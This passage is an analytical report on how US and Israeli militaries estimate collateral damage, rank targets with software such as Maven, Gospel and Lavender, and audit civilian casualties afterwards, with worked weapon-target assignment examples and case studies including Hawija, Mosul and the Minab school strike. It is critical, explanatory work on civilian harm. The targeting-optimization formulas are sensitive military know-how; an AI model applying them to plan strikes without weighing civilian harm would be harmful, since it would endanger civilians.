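The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the result as conservative, and parts of the calculation do raise the estimate, including the rounding and the use of maximum population densities. But there is no reason to expect these increases to offset the exclusions at any particular target. For example, overstating the number of people in a half-empty warehouse does not correct for leaving out the traffic on a busy road outside. Judging how close past estimates came to the real figures requires checks after the strikes.

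A strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija shows how much one exclusion can matter. On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s in the US-led coalition bombed a building where Islamic State made vehicle bombs. The explosives inside detonated and devastated the surrounding area. In 2019 the Dutch defence ministry acknowledged that about 70 people had died, both civilians and fighters. In January 2025 a Dutch commission of inquiry chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, found that the Dutch had depended too much on American information and could have known that civilians lived near the site.

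The attackers knew that the building was a bomb factory, but the standard radius depends only on the weapon they drop. The estimate therefore leaves out houses beyond that radius, however much explosive the factory holds. Legally, commanders must still count damage to homes from secondary explosions as incidental harm.

In *After the Strike* (2022), the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the Iraqi organisation Al-Ghad and researchers at Utrecht University put civilian deaths in Hawija at 85 or more. They also described survivors who were still living with injuries, damaged homes and lost livelihoods years later. The casualty estimate counts only people killed or injured, so it would have left out most of this lasting harm even with a perfect forecast of the second explosion.

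The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued their revised method six months after the strike. They had updated it with lessons from several operations, including the campaign against Islamic State, but they still excluded secondary explosions and told commanders only to "remain cognizant" of the risk. Planners rarely know how much explosive a building holds, but they could assume a small, a medium and a large amount and estimate how many homes each explosion would reach. That would give the commander a rough range, which is more useful than a warning alone.

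### Plumes, floods and power cuts

The estimate includes some harm far from the explosion. At level 1, analysts must check whether a strike could release toxic or radioactive material, cause a flood or start an uncontrollable fire. If the target is itself such a hazard, or planners cannot keep the weapon's effects away from one nearby, specialists do part of the estimate. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency models toxic plumes, and the Naval Oceanographic Office estimates casualties from damaged dams and raised waterways. The National Center for Medical Intelligence assesses the danger from contaminated air, food, water and soil. The analyst adds the casualties these specialists predict to the total from the formula.

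If planners can keep the weapon's effects away from a nearby hazard, the specialist analysis is optional. If a commander asks for it, the analyst notes what could happen if the weapon hit the hazard by mistake, but does not add those casualties to the total.

The American method can already add some indirect harm to the casualty estimate, such as deaths downstream of a broken dam. It does this when damage exposes people to something dangerous, such as chlorine or floodwater, but it has no equivalent step for damage that deprives people of something they need, such as electricity.

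For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat any power line that supplies civilians as a protected object, and analysts must try to keep it outside the circle. If they cannot, and nothing else is at risk, the result is "CDE 5 Low". The method accounts for possible damage to the line, but the casualty formula counts only people in the affected area, not those elsewhere who use the electricity.

Analysts might be able to count some of the harm from a blackout under environmental hazards. At that step, they assess whether the attack would have widespread, long-term or severe effects on civilian health, which could include the effects of a long power cut. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff define the analysis more narrowly, as a study of what happens when people are exposed to contaminated air, water or soil. Under that definition, cholera from untreated river water might just qualify, but it would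 be very hard to include the death of a patient whose ventilator has stopped.

In their guidance on cyber operations and other information capabilities, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that damage can spread through a network shared by soldiers and civilians, and that planners need detailed intelligence to identify the second-order and higher-order effects. The number of links between two points on the network may matter more than the distance in miles. In 2015 there was no joint method for estimating such effects, so the Joint Chiefs told regional commands to develop methods with US Cyber Command and others.

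The same reasoning would apply to a bombed substation. The hospital loses power whether the attackers destroy the transformers or switch them off remotely, and in both cases the hospital's connection to the substation matters more than its distance from it. Yet the standard method for a bomb has planners draw a circle around the target, while the guidance for a cyberattack directs them to study the network.

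The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* includes some deaths from power cuts in proportionality assessments, so this gap does not show that the United States considers the patients legally irrelevant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also state that the method neither adds to nor reduces a commander's legal obligations and is not evidence of customary law. Because the standard worksheet does not estimate these deaths, a commander who wants to weigh them must get an estimate elsewhere.

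*Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), gives the example of a strike on a power plant that supplies a hospital. It calls for "a particular effort" to estimate the indirect consequences for civilians, though the passage does not explain how to calculate them. It also says that estimates of damage to buildings should consider the damage's cultural, economic and environmental significance.

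The two countries also set their limits differently. The French defence staff set the maximum probability of death or injury that civilians may face, and CICDE gives 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent as example limits for death. The American tables have fixed limits on the probability of injury or building damage, and the casualty threshold then applies to the number of people. A French planner attacking the substation is told to look for the hospital, but an American planner could complete the whole worksheet without knowing that the hospital depends on the substation.

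## How targeting software ranks targets and what its scores omit

A person or a program proposes a target before anyone estimates the casualties of striking it. Claims about targeting programs usually rest on detection accuracy (how often the software recognises an object correctly), target value (how much the target matters to the enemy), or throughput (how many targets a staff handles in a given time). A program could do well on all three without any data on who else depends on the target.

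### Detection accuracy

A detection model is a program that finds objects in images. Developers train it on pictures in which people have outlined and labeled objects such as tanks or radar masts. Given a new image, the model draws a box around each object it detects and adds a label and a confidence score, which is its estimate of the probability that the label is correct. Detection accuracy is the share of labels that prove correct when checked.

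Few accuracy figures for military models are public, and those are old. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on the Maven Smart System, the main US platform for combining intelligence and finding targets. In that data, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Its models may have improved since then.

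A confidence score can be much less accurate than these figures suggest. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force model that was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. He said it had been trained on the wrong data. The model was poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence did not match how often it was right over many cases. If it marked 100 vehicles as missile launchers, a planner who trusted the confidence score would expect about 10 mistakes, but there would be about 75. Hiding every label with a confidence below 80 per cent would not remove these mistakes, because their confidence scores would be about 90 per cent.

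A single accuracy figure also combines two errors with different consequences. The attacker loses a target if the model misses a launcher, but a driver may die if it labels a delivery lorry as a launcher. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore pose very different risks to civilians.

Better detection would protect the lorry driver but not the hospital in the substation example. Even a correct label for the substation leaves out the hospital, because the image shows the transformers but not the buildings they supply. A building can also be labelled correctly while the record of its use is out of date. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that an outdated record led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

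### Target value and the assignment formula

Detection produces a list of objects, but someone still has to decide which matter most. A value score rates each target's importance as a number. Assigning the score requires intelligence about how the enemy's forces depend on the target, and usually human judgement as well.

The standard mathematical use of such scores is the weapon-target assignment problem, which asks how to divide a limited stock of weapons among targets. Researchers have studied it since the 1950s. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the textbook version:

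minimise Σj Vj Πi (1 − pij)^xij

- j numbers the targets and i numbers the types of weapon.
- Vj is the value of target j.
- pij is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys target j, so 1 − pij is the probability that the target survives that weapon.
- xij is the number of weapons of type i that the plan assigns to target j. It must be zero or a positive whole number.
- Πi means "multiply over all types of weapon", which gives the probability that target j survives everything fired at it.
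- Σj means "add up over all targets".

The plan also cannot use more weapons of any type than the force has. If Wi is the stock of type i, then Σj xij ≤ Wi.

The formula gives the expected value of the targets left standing. Suppose a force has two identical bombs, each with a 0.5 chance of destroying whatever it is aimed at. The headquarters has a value of 10 and a radar has a value of 6. (These figures and those in the later examples are invented.)

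Both bombs on the headquarters: 10 × 0.5² + 6 = 8.5

One bomb on each: 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.5 = 8

The program divides the bombs between the headquarters and the radar because a second bomb would remove 3 units of expected value at the radar but only 2.5 at the headquarters, which the first bomb may already have destroyed. The multiplication assumes that the bombs succeed or fail independently. If both rely on the same wrong coordinates, they will probably fail together.

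The number of possible plans grows too fast for a program to try them all. Ahuja and colleagues could find the best plan for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and a nearly optimal one for 200 of each within a few seconds. The target values are inputs to the calculation, so finding the best plan for them doesn't show whether they are sensible.

Researchers have extended the formula in many ways, mostly to save the attacker's own resources. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, adds the cost of the weapons and a minimum probability of hitting particular targets. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) tests its method on a version with two goals, leaving few surviving targets and using few weapons. The further constraints Ahuja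 and colleagues suggest concern the number of weapons per target and the target's survival.

*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for several platforms with limited communications to divide targets among themselves. Some of the co-authors work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The paper's introduction credits advanced assignment algorithms with minimising collateral damage, but its objective function contains only the surviving value of the targets and the cost of the weapons. A plan that uses fewer weapons may hurt fewer people, but ranking plans by this function would still favour the cheaper of two bombs with an equal chance of destroying the target, even if it had twice the blast radius.

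The omission matters less in missile defence, the setting for much of this research, because the targets are incoming missiles or drones and destroying them usually protects civilians. Norkin's approach to defending infrastructure also accounts for damage to the defended sites, so the mathematics can include damage to a power station. A defender includes that damage because they want to keep the station running, but an attacker would need a separate reason to include harm to the enemy's civilians.

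### Adding a casualty threshold

Developers could add civilian harm to the assignment formula as a constraint. The program would work out a casualty estimate C for each plan, using the floor-area formula from the previous section, and reject any plan with C above a threshold N. Suppose it has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Value destroyed | Casualty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 3 |
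| B | 8.5 | 0 |
| C | 9.1 | 20 |

With a threshold of 3, the program rejects plan C and ranks A above B because A destroys half a unit more value. A's three expected casualties don't lower its score, since the constraint only checks whether the estimate is above 3. The program would rank B above A only if the threshold were lower than 3 or if each casualty reduced the score by more than one sixth of a unit.

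Suppose plan A also cuts the power to the hospital, and four patients die. They are outside the weapon's radius, so the casualty estimate for A is still 3 and A still ranks first. If the estimate included the patients, it would be 7, and the program would reject A and rank B first.

Raising the threshold to 20 makes plan C eligible again, and C now ranks first. It is expected to destroy 0.1 units more value than A and cause 17 more casualties. Because a higher threshold can only add plans, the expected value destroyed by the top-ranked plan can only rise or stay the same, while its expected casualties may rise as far as the new limit.

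Using a threshold in this way does not meet all the law's requirements. The duty to take precautions may require planners to choose B if 8.5 units amount to about the same military advantage as 9.0. A commander could choose B if the program displayed both plans with their casualty estimates, but not if it displayed only the plan it selected. The program's threshold is stricter than the American one, under which planners would refer plan C to a higher authority instead of rejecting it.

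The example is hypothetical, but the mechanism it shows could operate in a real system. Military researchers do study the assignment problem. *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, for example, is a thesis Kline wrote at the US Air Force Institute of Technology while an army captain. But neither the US nor the Israeli armed forces have published the formula, if there is one, that their software uses to rank targets.

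### Throughput

Throughput is easy to measure. Defence officials say Maven helped US forces identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The same article repeats a claim that about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps now match the output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war.

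These figures measure different things. At Whitworth's rate, Maven would produce 96,000 recommendations in 96 hours, nearly 50 times the number of targets that officials say US forces bombed. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. There is no report of a unit working at that rate, but the calculation shows how little a throughput figure reveals about how carefully people check recommendations. Throughput also doesn't measure whether the targets were correct, how much they mattered or whom the strikes harmed.

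A staff under pressure to produce more targets can do so by accepting less certain ones. Suppose a detection model with a high confidence cut-off proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are correct. With a lower cut-off, it proposes 300, of which 210 are correct. The number of targets triples, but the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 90.

Faster software could also protect civilians, since a staff that receives its target list in a minute instead of a day has more time to find out what a substation supplies. The benefit depends on whether commanders use that time to check targets or to carry out more strikes. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, a think-tank essay based largely on press reports, states that AI tools have allowed the Israeli army to produce as many targets in a month as previously took a year. It argues that this leaves fewer opportunities to verify each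 one.

### What Maven does

Maven began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to detect and track objects in drone video. The current system, developed by the American company Palantir, does much more. By March 2026 every US regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. An agreement of 1 October allows all Marine Corps commands to use it.

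DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a demonstration of Maven that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave in March 2026. Maven combines several data feeds on one screen. With a few clicks, a user turns an object on the map into a "detection" and passes it into a workflow. The system then proposes courses of action, and officials use it to work out the "best asset" to attack the target. They can then start to carry out their chosen approach from the same system.

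Tom's Hardware, citing Palantir's own demonstrations, reports that Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources. It draws yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Its "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes which platform and munition to use against each target.

The recommender's task is much like weapon-target assignment, but it may not use the textbook formula. Public accounts do not include the criteria for choosing the "best" asset. It could be the nearest aircraft, the cheapest suitable weapon or the one with the lowest casualty estimate, and these criteria would often lead to different choices.

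The blue outlines are evidence that Maven displays at least some protected sites. But because the no-strike list may omit substations, an operator could see a yellow box around the substation and a blue outline around the hospital, with no sign that the substation powers the hospital.

Pentagon officials have declined to discuss Maven in more detail, citing operational security. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out some of what the system does. The official also rejected the impression that AI was running the war in the Middle East. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official distinguished between a platform that produces targets for people to review and one from which commanders direct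 the attacks. The official said that Maven, as a program of record, could in theory become the second kind.

Palantir says that its system makes no lethal decisions itself and that people always control the selection and approval of targets, according to Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026). Even if that is always true, it doesn't explain how the software ranks the options people see.

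### Language models in Maven

Maven also contains large language models, programs like ChatGPT that generate text in response to instructions. For much of 2026, the best known model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic.

Reports differ on Claude's role in targeting. Military Times states, without naming a source, that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The BBC's sources, as summarised in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, described a more limited role, in which Claude and other language models received data from Maven and helped to identify potential targets and write one-page reports for superiors. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude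 Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This concerns how developers built parts of Maven and does not show that Claude chose targets.

If a language model does rank targets by importance, its scores depend on its instructions and the documents it receives rather than on a fixed formula. This could help the hospital, because the model might take account of a sentence about the hospital's power supply that the assignment formula has no place for. But nobody could rely on this, since the model might equally ignore the sentence. One contractor complained to Military Times that Grok, a rival model from xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

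Maven stopped using Claude after a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He also said that Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them better, and had found Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

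On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using all Anthropic products, and a spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that several unnamed people said the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They also said that Claude had been embedded in Maven, which seems to conflict with Michael's timetable. Both accounts could be true if the department's use of Claude that week was outside Maven.

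Changing the model could reorder a target list even if the intelligence stayed the same. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon compared the old and new models' rankings before the switch.

### Gospel and Lavender

Most of what is known about Israel's targeting software comes from journalists who interviewed unnamed soldiers and intelligence officers. The Arab Reform Initiative essay describes three systems used in the war in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) identifies buildings from which armed groups may operate, Lavender identifies suspected members of those groups, and "Where's Daddy" tracks people through their phones.

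The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham gave the fullest account of Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six intelligence officers told him that it rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. By their account, the rating resembles a detection model's confidence score and doesn't estimate how much a person's death would weaken the group or how many relatives live in the same house.

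The process apparently treated civilian harm as a separate limit. According to the Arab Reform Initiative essay, the New York Times found that Israel had raised the number of civilians whom officers could put at risk in a strike from 10 to 20, and had allowed harm to more than 100 case by case. In the assignment example, raising the threshold from 3 to 20 moved the most harmful plan to first place. A higher limit in Gaza could have had a similar effect, but the reports describe officers applying the limits to strikes, not a program searching for the most valuable plan within them.

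The essay also repeats reports that people spent only 20 seconds approving a target the software had identified. That may be long enough to confirm one or two facts about a person, but it is too short to find out what else depends on the building unless that information is already on the screen.

The Israeli military disputes much of this and argues that its systems make attacks more precise. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It denied using AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It also said that analysts had to check each target independently and that its procedures required an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage. In reply to the New York Times, it acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the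 Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 but maintained that its forces had acted lawfully.

Part of this disagreement is about words, since a database can also contain ratings, but the more important conflict is over how analysts used the results. A rule that requires an independent check does not show how long the check took, and interviews with six officers cannot establish how often others followed the rule. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how often they rejected one would help settle this, but the Israeli military has not released them.

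### Power targets

In November 2023, Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had a category called "power targets", which included high-rise blocks and public buildings such as universities and banks. Sources who had helped plan or carry out such strikes in the past told him that the purpose was to shock Palestinian society so that civilians would pressure Hamas.

If the sources are right, planners counted a political effect as a gain when they chose these targets. The proportionality rule does not allow this. A building without a military use or purpose is not a lawful target at all. The Israeli military responded that it attacks military targets and complies with international law, and that Hamas places its forces and equipment among civilians.

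Abraham's investigation linked the scale of the bombing to Gospel's ability to produce targets quickly. It did not establish that Gospel scored targets higher if bombing them would put pressure on civilians. People may have defined the category of target and used the software to find buildings that fit it.

In the substation example, the assignment formula gives the blackout in the town a weight of zero. If planners raised Vj because they hoped the blackout would turn residents against their government, that weight would become positive, and the substation would rank higher the more homes it supplied.

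## How strikes are checked afterwards and what the checks have found

After a strike, staff could compare the estimated number of casualties with the number of people the weapon actually killed or injured. This requires a reliable count, but US forces designed most of their post-strike records to show whether the attack worked.

### The records of a strike

US forces assess strikes under instruction CJCSI 3162. The Joint Targeting School teaches the method in a five-day course, *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual describes three kinds of assessment.

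In a battle damage assessment, analysts describe the physical damage, judge how well the target still works and how long repairs will take, and estimate the effect on the enemy system the target served. After the strike on the substation, they might report two wrecked transformers, a power cut of about three weeks and a fall in radio traffic from the headquarters. A munitions effectiveness assessment covers how the weapon performed, including whether it hit the aimpoint and exploded as intended. A collateral damage assessment covers harm to people and objects other than the target, such as the block of flats beside the substation.

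Because the manual leaves most higher-order effects out of this phase, analysts don't have to look for harm that appears weeks later in any of the three assessments. If cholera broke out two months after the strike, they would probably have finished long before.

Commands also assess reports that a strike hurt civilians, and these can arrive months later. CJTF-OIR (2024), the US-led task force against Islamic State, publishes the deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects that "more likely than not" resulted from an operation. The Department of Defense applied the same standard in its casualty report for 2024. The renamed Department of War (2026) limits its report for 2025 to casualties "attributed to the use of U.S.-operated weapons", and gives a munition fired from an aircraft as an example. A patient's death after a power cut might fit that wording, but only if someone traced it to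 a strike.

The "more likely than not" standard also affects the totals. Suppose the evidence in each of ten strikes gives a 40 per cent chance that one civilian died. The best estimate of the total is four deaths, but the official count is zero, because no single death is more likely than not. If the chance were 60 per cent, the best estimate would be six and the official count ten. The standard makes sense for deciding whether to acknowledge a particular death, but adding up those decisions gives a poor estimate of the total. When investigators see strikes mainly from the air, their evidence of civilian deaths will often be weak, so the total is likely to be too low.

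### Testing the casualty estimates

Casualty estimates, like a detection model's confidence scores, can be poorly calibrated. A 2018 study of civilian casualties stated that the American method for estimating them had "never been calibrated with real world data". Its co-author Larry Lewis, of the research organisation CNA, had also worked on a 2010 study for the Joint Staff that called for testing the method against such data. Defense Daily reported in January 2021 that the Pentagon had released no information on how well DCiDE, the main software for making the estimates, helped reduce casualties. Lewis told the outlet the test had not happened because no office was responsible for it and nobody had set aside money.

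The test would start by comparing predicted casualties with recorded ones. In an invented example, an armed force has carried out 200 strikes and predicted a total of 100 casualties. Official records show 60 casualties and independent records show 180. If the official count is right, the method overestimates casualties, and commanders may be rejecting acceptable strikes. If the independent count is right, the method underestimates them, and the strikes that commanders approved caused nearly twice as many casualties as they had expected.

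To find out which count is better, the force could pick strikes at random and send investigators to the sites. Collecting more records of the same kind would not settle the question, because the same errors may recur in each count. If investigators visited 20 sites and found 16 casualties, the estimated total for all 200 strikes would be about 160, much closer to the independent count. The choice has to be random, since strikes that led to complaints probably hurt more people than average. Investigators may be unable to visit sites in enemy territory.

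Even a trustworthy total can hide where the method fails. Suppose the independent count is correct and the strikes divide as follows:

| Strikes | Estimate for each strike | Total estimate | Actual casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 100 |

The method works well for the 50 strikes that planners expected to cause harm. All the unexpected casualties come from the 150 strikes that they expected to cause none. Multiplying every estimate by 1.8 would make the totals agree (50 × 3.6 = 180), but it would make the 50 accurate estimates too high and leave the other 150 at zero. A useful correction would have to identify what the 150 strikes had in common, such as old population data or a particular type of building.

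Choosing the option with the lowest estimate also distorts the comparison. Suppose there are two ways to attack each target, and either would hurt two people. Each option's estimate is independently as likely to be 1 as 3, so the estimates average 2 and the method is calibrated. But planners who always pick the lower estimate will choose an option with an estimate of 1 three times out of four. The strikes they carry out will have an average estimate of 1.5, but each will hurt two people. Software that searched hundreds of options for the lowest estimate would widen the gap.

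The predictions and the records must also count the same things. The American estimate combines deaths and injuries, whereas independent monitors often give deaths as their main figure. The method can appear perfectly calibrated even if both the estimate and the record leave out patients who die after a power cut.

### The Mosul strike of 2017

Lewis told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings systematically cause casualties that the people approving the strikes did not anticipate. On 17 March 2017, a US air strike in west Mosul, Iraq, targeted two snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died.

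Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres, and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were likely to be inside, so the planners did not make even a quick casualty estimate. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who investigated the strike, found that the commander who approved it did not know over 100 civilians were in the building and would have refused the strike if he had known. But John Emery, who has written about the ethics of casualty estimation, told Defense Daily that the military had assumed away a high probability of civilian casualties.

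A back-test of formal estimates would leave this strike out because the planners made no estimate. The standard formula would not have accounted for the planted explosives, but an estimate with the right number of occupants might still have prevented the deaths. A proper test would therefore have to include strikes for which nobody made an estimate.

### Official and independent counts

The two counts can differ by much more than in the invented example. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war, compares them for Somalia in *US Forces in Somalia*. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths there. Airwars puts the number at 91 to 167, which is 18 to 33 times as many. Counting every local allegation gives 244 to 407.

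Airwars' estimate includes deaths that US forces have confirmed, and others if at least two credible sources report the incident and a US strike nearby is confirmed or likely. US investigators can see strike video and secret intelligence, but may have nobody to interview. Local sources can reach relatives and hospitals, but they may be wrong about who fired or whether a dead man was a fighter, so the true figure could be lower than Airwars' range. But the official figure can be right only if nearly all the incidents in Airwars' estimate that US forces have not confirmed are mistakes.

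Governments sometimes acknowledge civilian deaths only after independent monitors have recorded them. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the United States accepted that two 2025 strikes in Yemen, one of them on a port, had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars had already documented both strikes. A back-test run on official records at the end of 2025 would probably have missed these deaths, and with them a large part of the year's harm.

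Testing what difference AI makes is even harder. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular air strikes. Unless each strike record includes whether AI was used, nobody can compare strikes with and without it.

AI's role in one strike became public only after seven years. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts that the AI system Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The account of Maven's part comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. A man named Barakat said helicopters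 hit him and two friends as they drove home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm, and both friends died.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the mistake was about the people inside, so the detection would have counted as a success in a test of detection accuracy.

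### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the toll at more than 150, Lawfare puts it at 175 or more, and an opinion piece by Hudson reports Iranian figures from 155 to over 175.

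The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated it from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media.

The most detailed account of the error comes from unnamed officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg, as summarised by the New Indian Express. They said the main intelligence database for targeting still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Satellite images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings that had been there for years.

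The old entry then passed through reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, who remained highly confident that the target was military. Each review could have caught the mistake, but the reviews were not independent if they all relied on the same entry. Five reviewers who each catch half of all errors would together miss only about 3 per cent if they worked from separate evidence, but extra reviewers add almost nothing if they all trust the same wrong record.

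The planners were also short of time. The officials told Bloomberg that the military had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days because diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the war. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if only one record in 500 were wrong, 1,000 targets would include about two misidentified sites.

Former officials and other sources told Albergotti that people, not AI, had caused the error. They said the base would have been on a list of fixed targets that the military had built up over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti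 argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search would have found the school.

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a larger role for the software. The planners used Maven to combine intelligence and prioritise targets, and some personnel expected it to point out inconsistent or outdated information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company later developed Maven features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that could rule the target out.

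These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Nobody has produced evidence that software chose the school or created the false entry. But the software could have contributed without malfunctioning if the staff thought Maven was checking the data and Palantir thought this was the military's job. Planners may then have examined old entries less carefully. Records of what Maven showed them, and of what their training covered about its limits, would help to show whether that happened.

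Hudson reports that an initial US inquiry found American forces were probably responsible. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, adds that an independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the full investigation by November 2026, so claims about the 2019 note, the missed reviews and the role of Maven still depend on unnamed officials.

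The strike on the school was a misidentification, and no model of indirect harm would have corrected it. Such a model assumes that the target has been identified correctly and estimates the effects of destroying it. It might have calculated the lost electricity or the blocked road, but it would not have accounted for children in a building that the database listed as part of a naval base. The standard casualty estimate has the same weakness.

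More basic measures could have helped. Linking the two databases might have put the analyst's note in front of the planners. The usual search of recent images for sites missing from the no-strike list might also have helped, since a playground is the kind of sign analysts should look for. It is not publicly known whether anyone made that search at Minab.

### Maven in Somalia

Minab is a single case, so it cannot show whether AI makes strikes more or less harmful on average. Airwars and The Intercept tried to answer that question using older data in an investigation published on 18 November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version, cites Manson's reporting that US forces introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after.

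Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog post, summarises the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose more than threefold, mainly because there were more strikes. At the first period's rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the second period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise of about a third in deaths per strike, to 0.52.

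The increase per strike is uncertain because the numbers are small. One in seven of the 64 strikes in the first period is about nine. At the later rate of one in five, there would have been about 13, and chance alone could easily explain a difference of four. The death counts vary even more, since a single strike can kill many people.

Any of several other changes made at about the same time could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened rules that had required commanders there to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

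The comparison also treats every strike after December 2017 as one Maven might have contributed to, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about Maven's role, so his main finding is that there is no evidence for its advocates' claims that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this finding but do not show that Maven caused the extra deaths.

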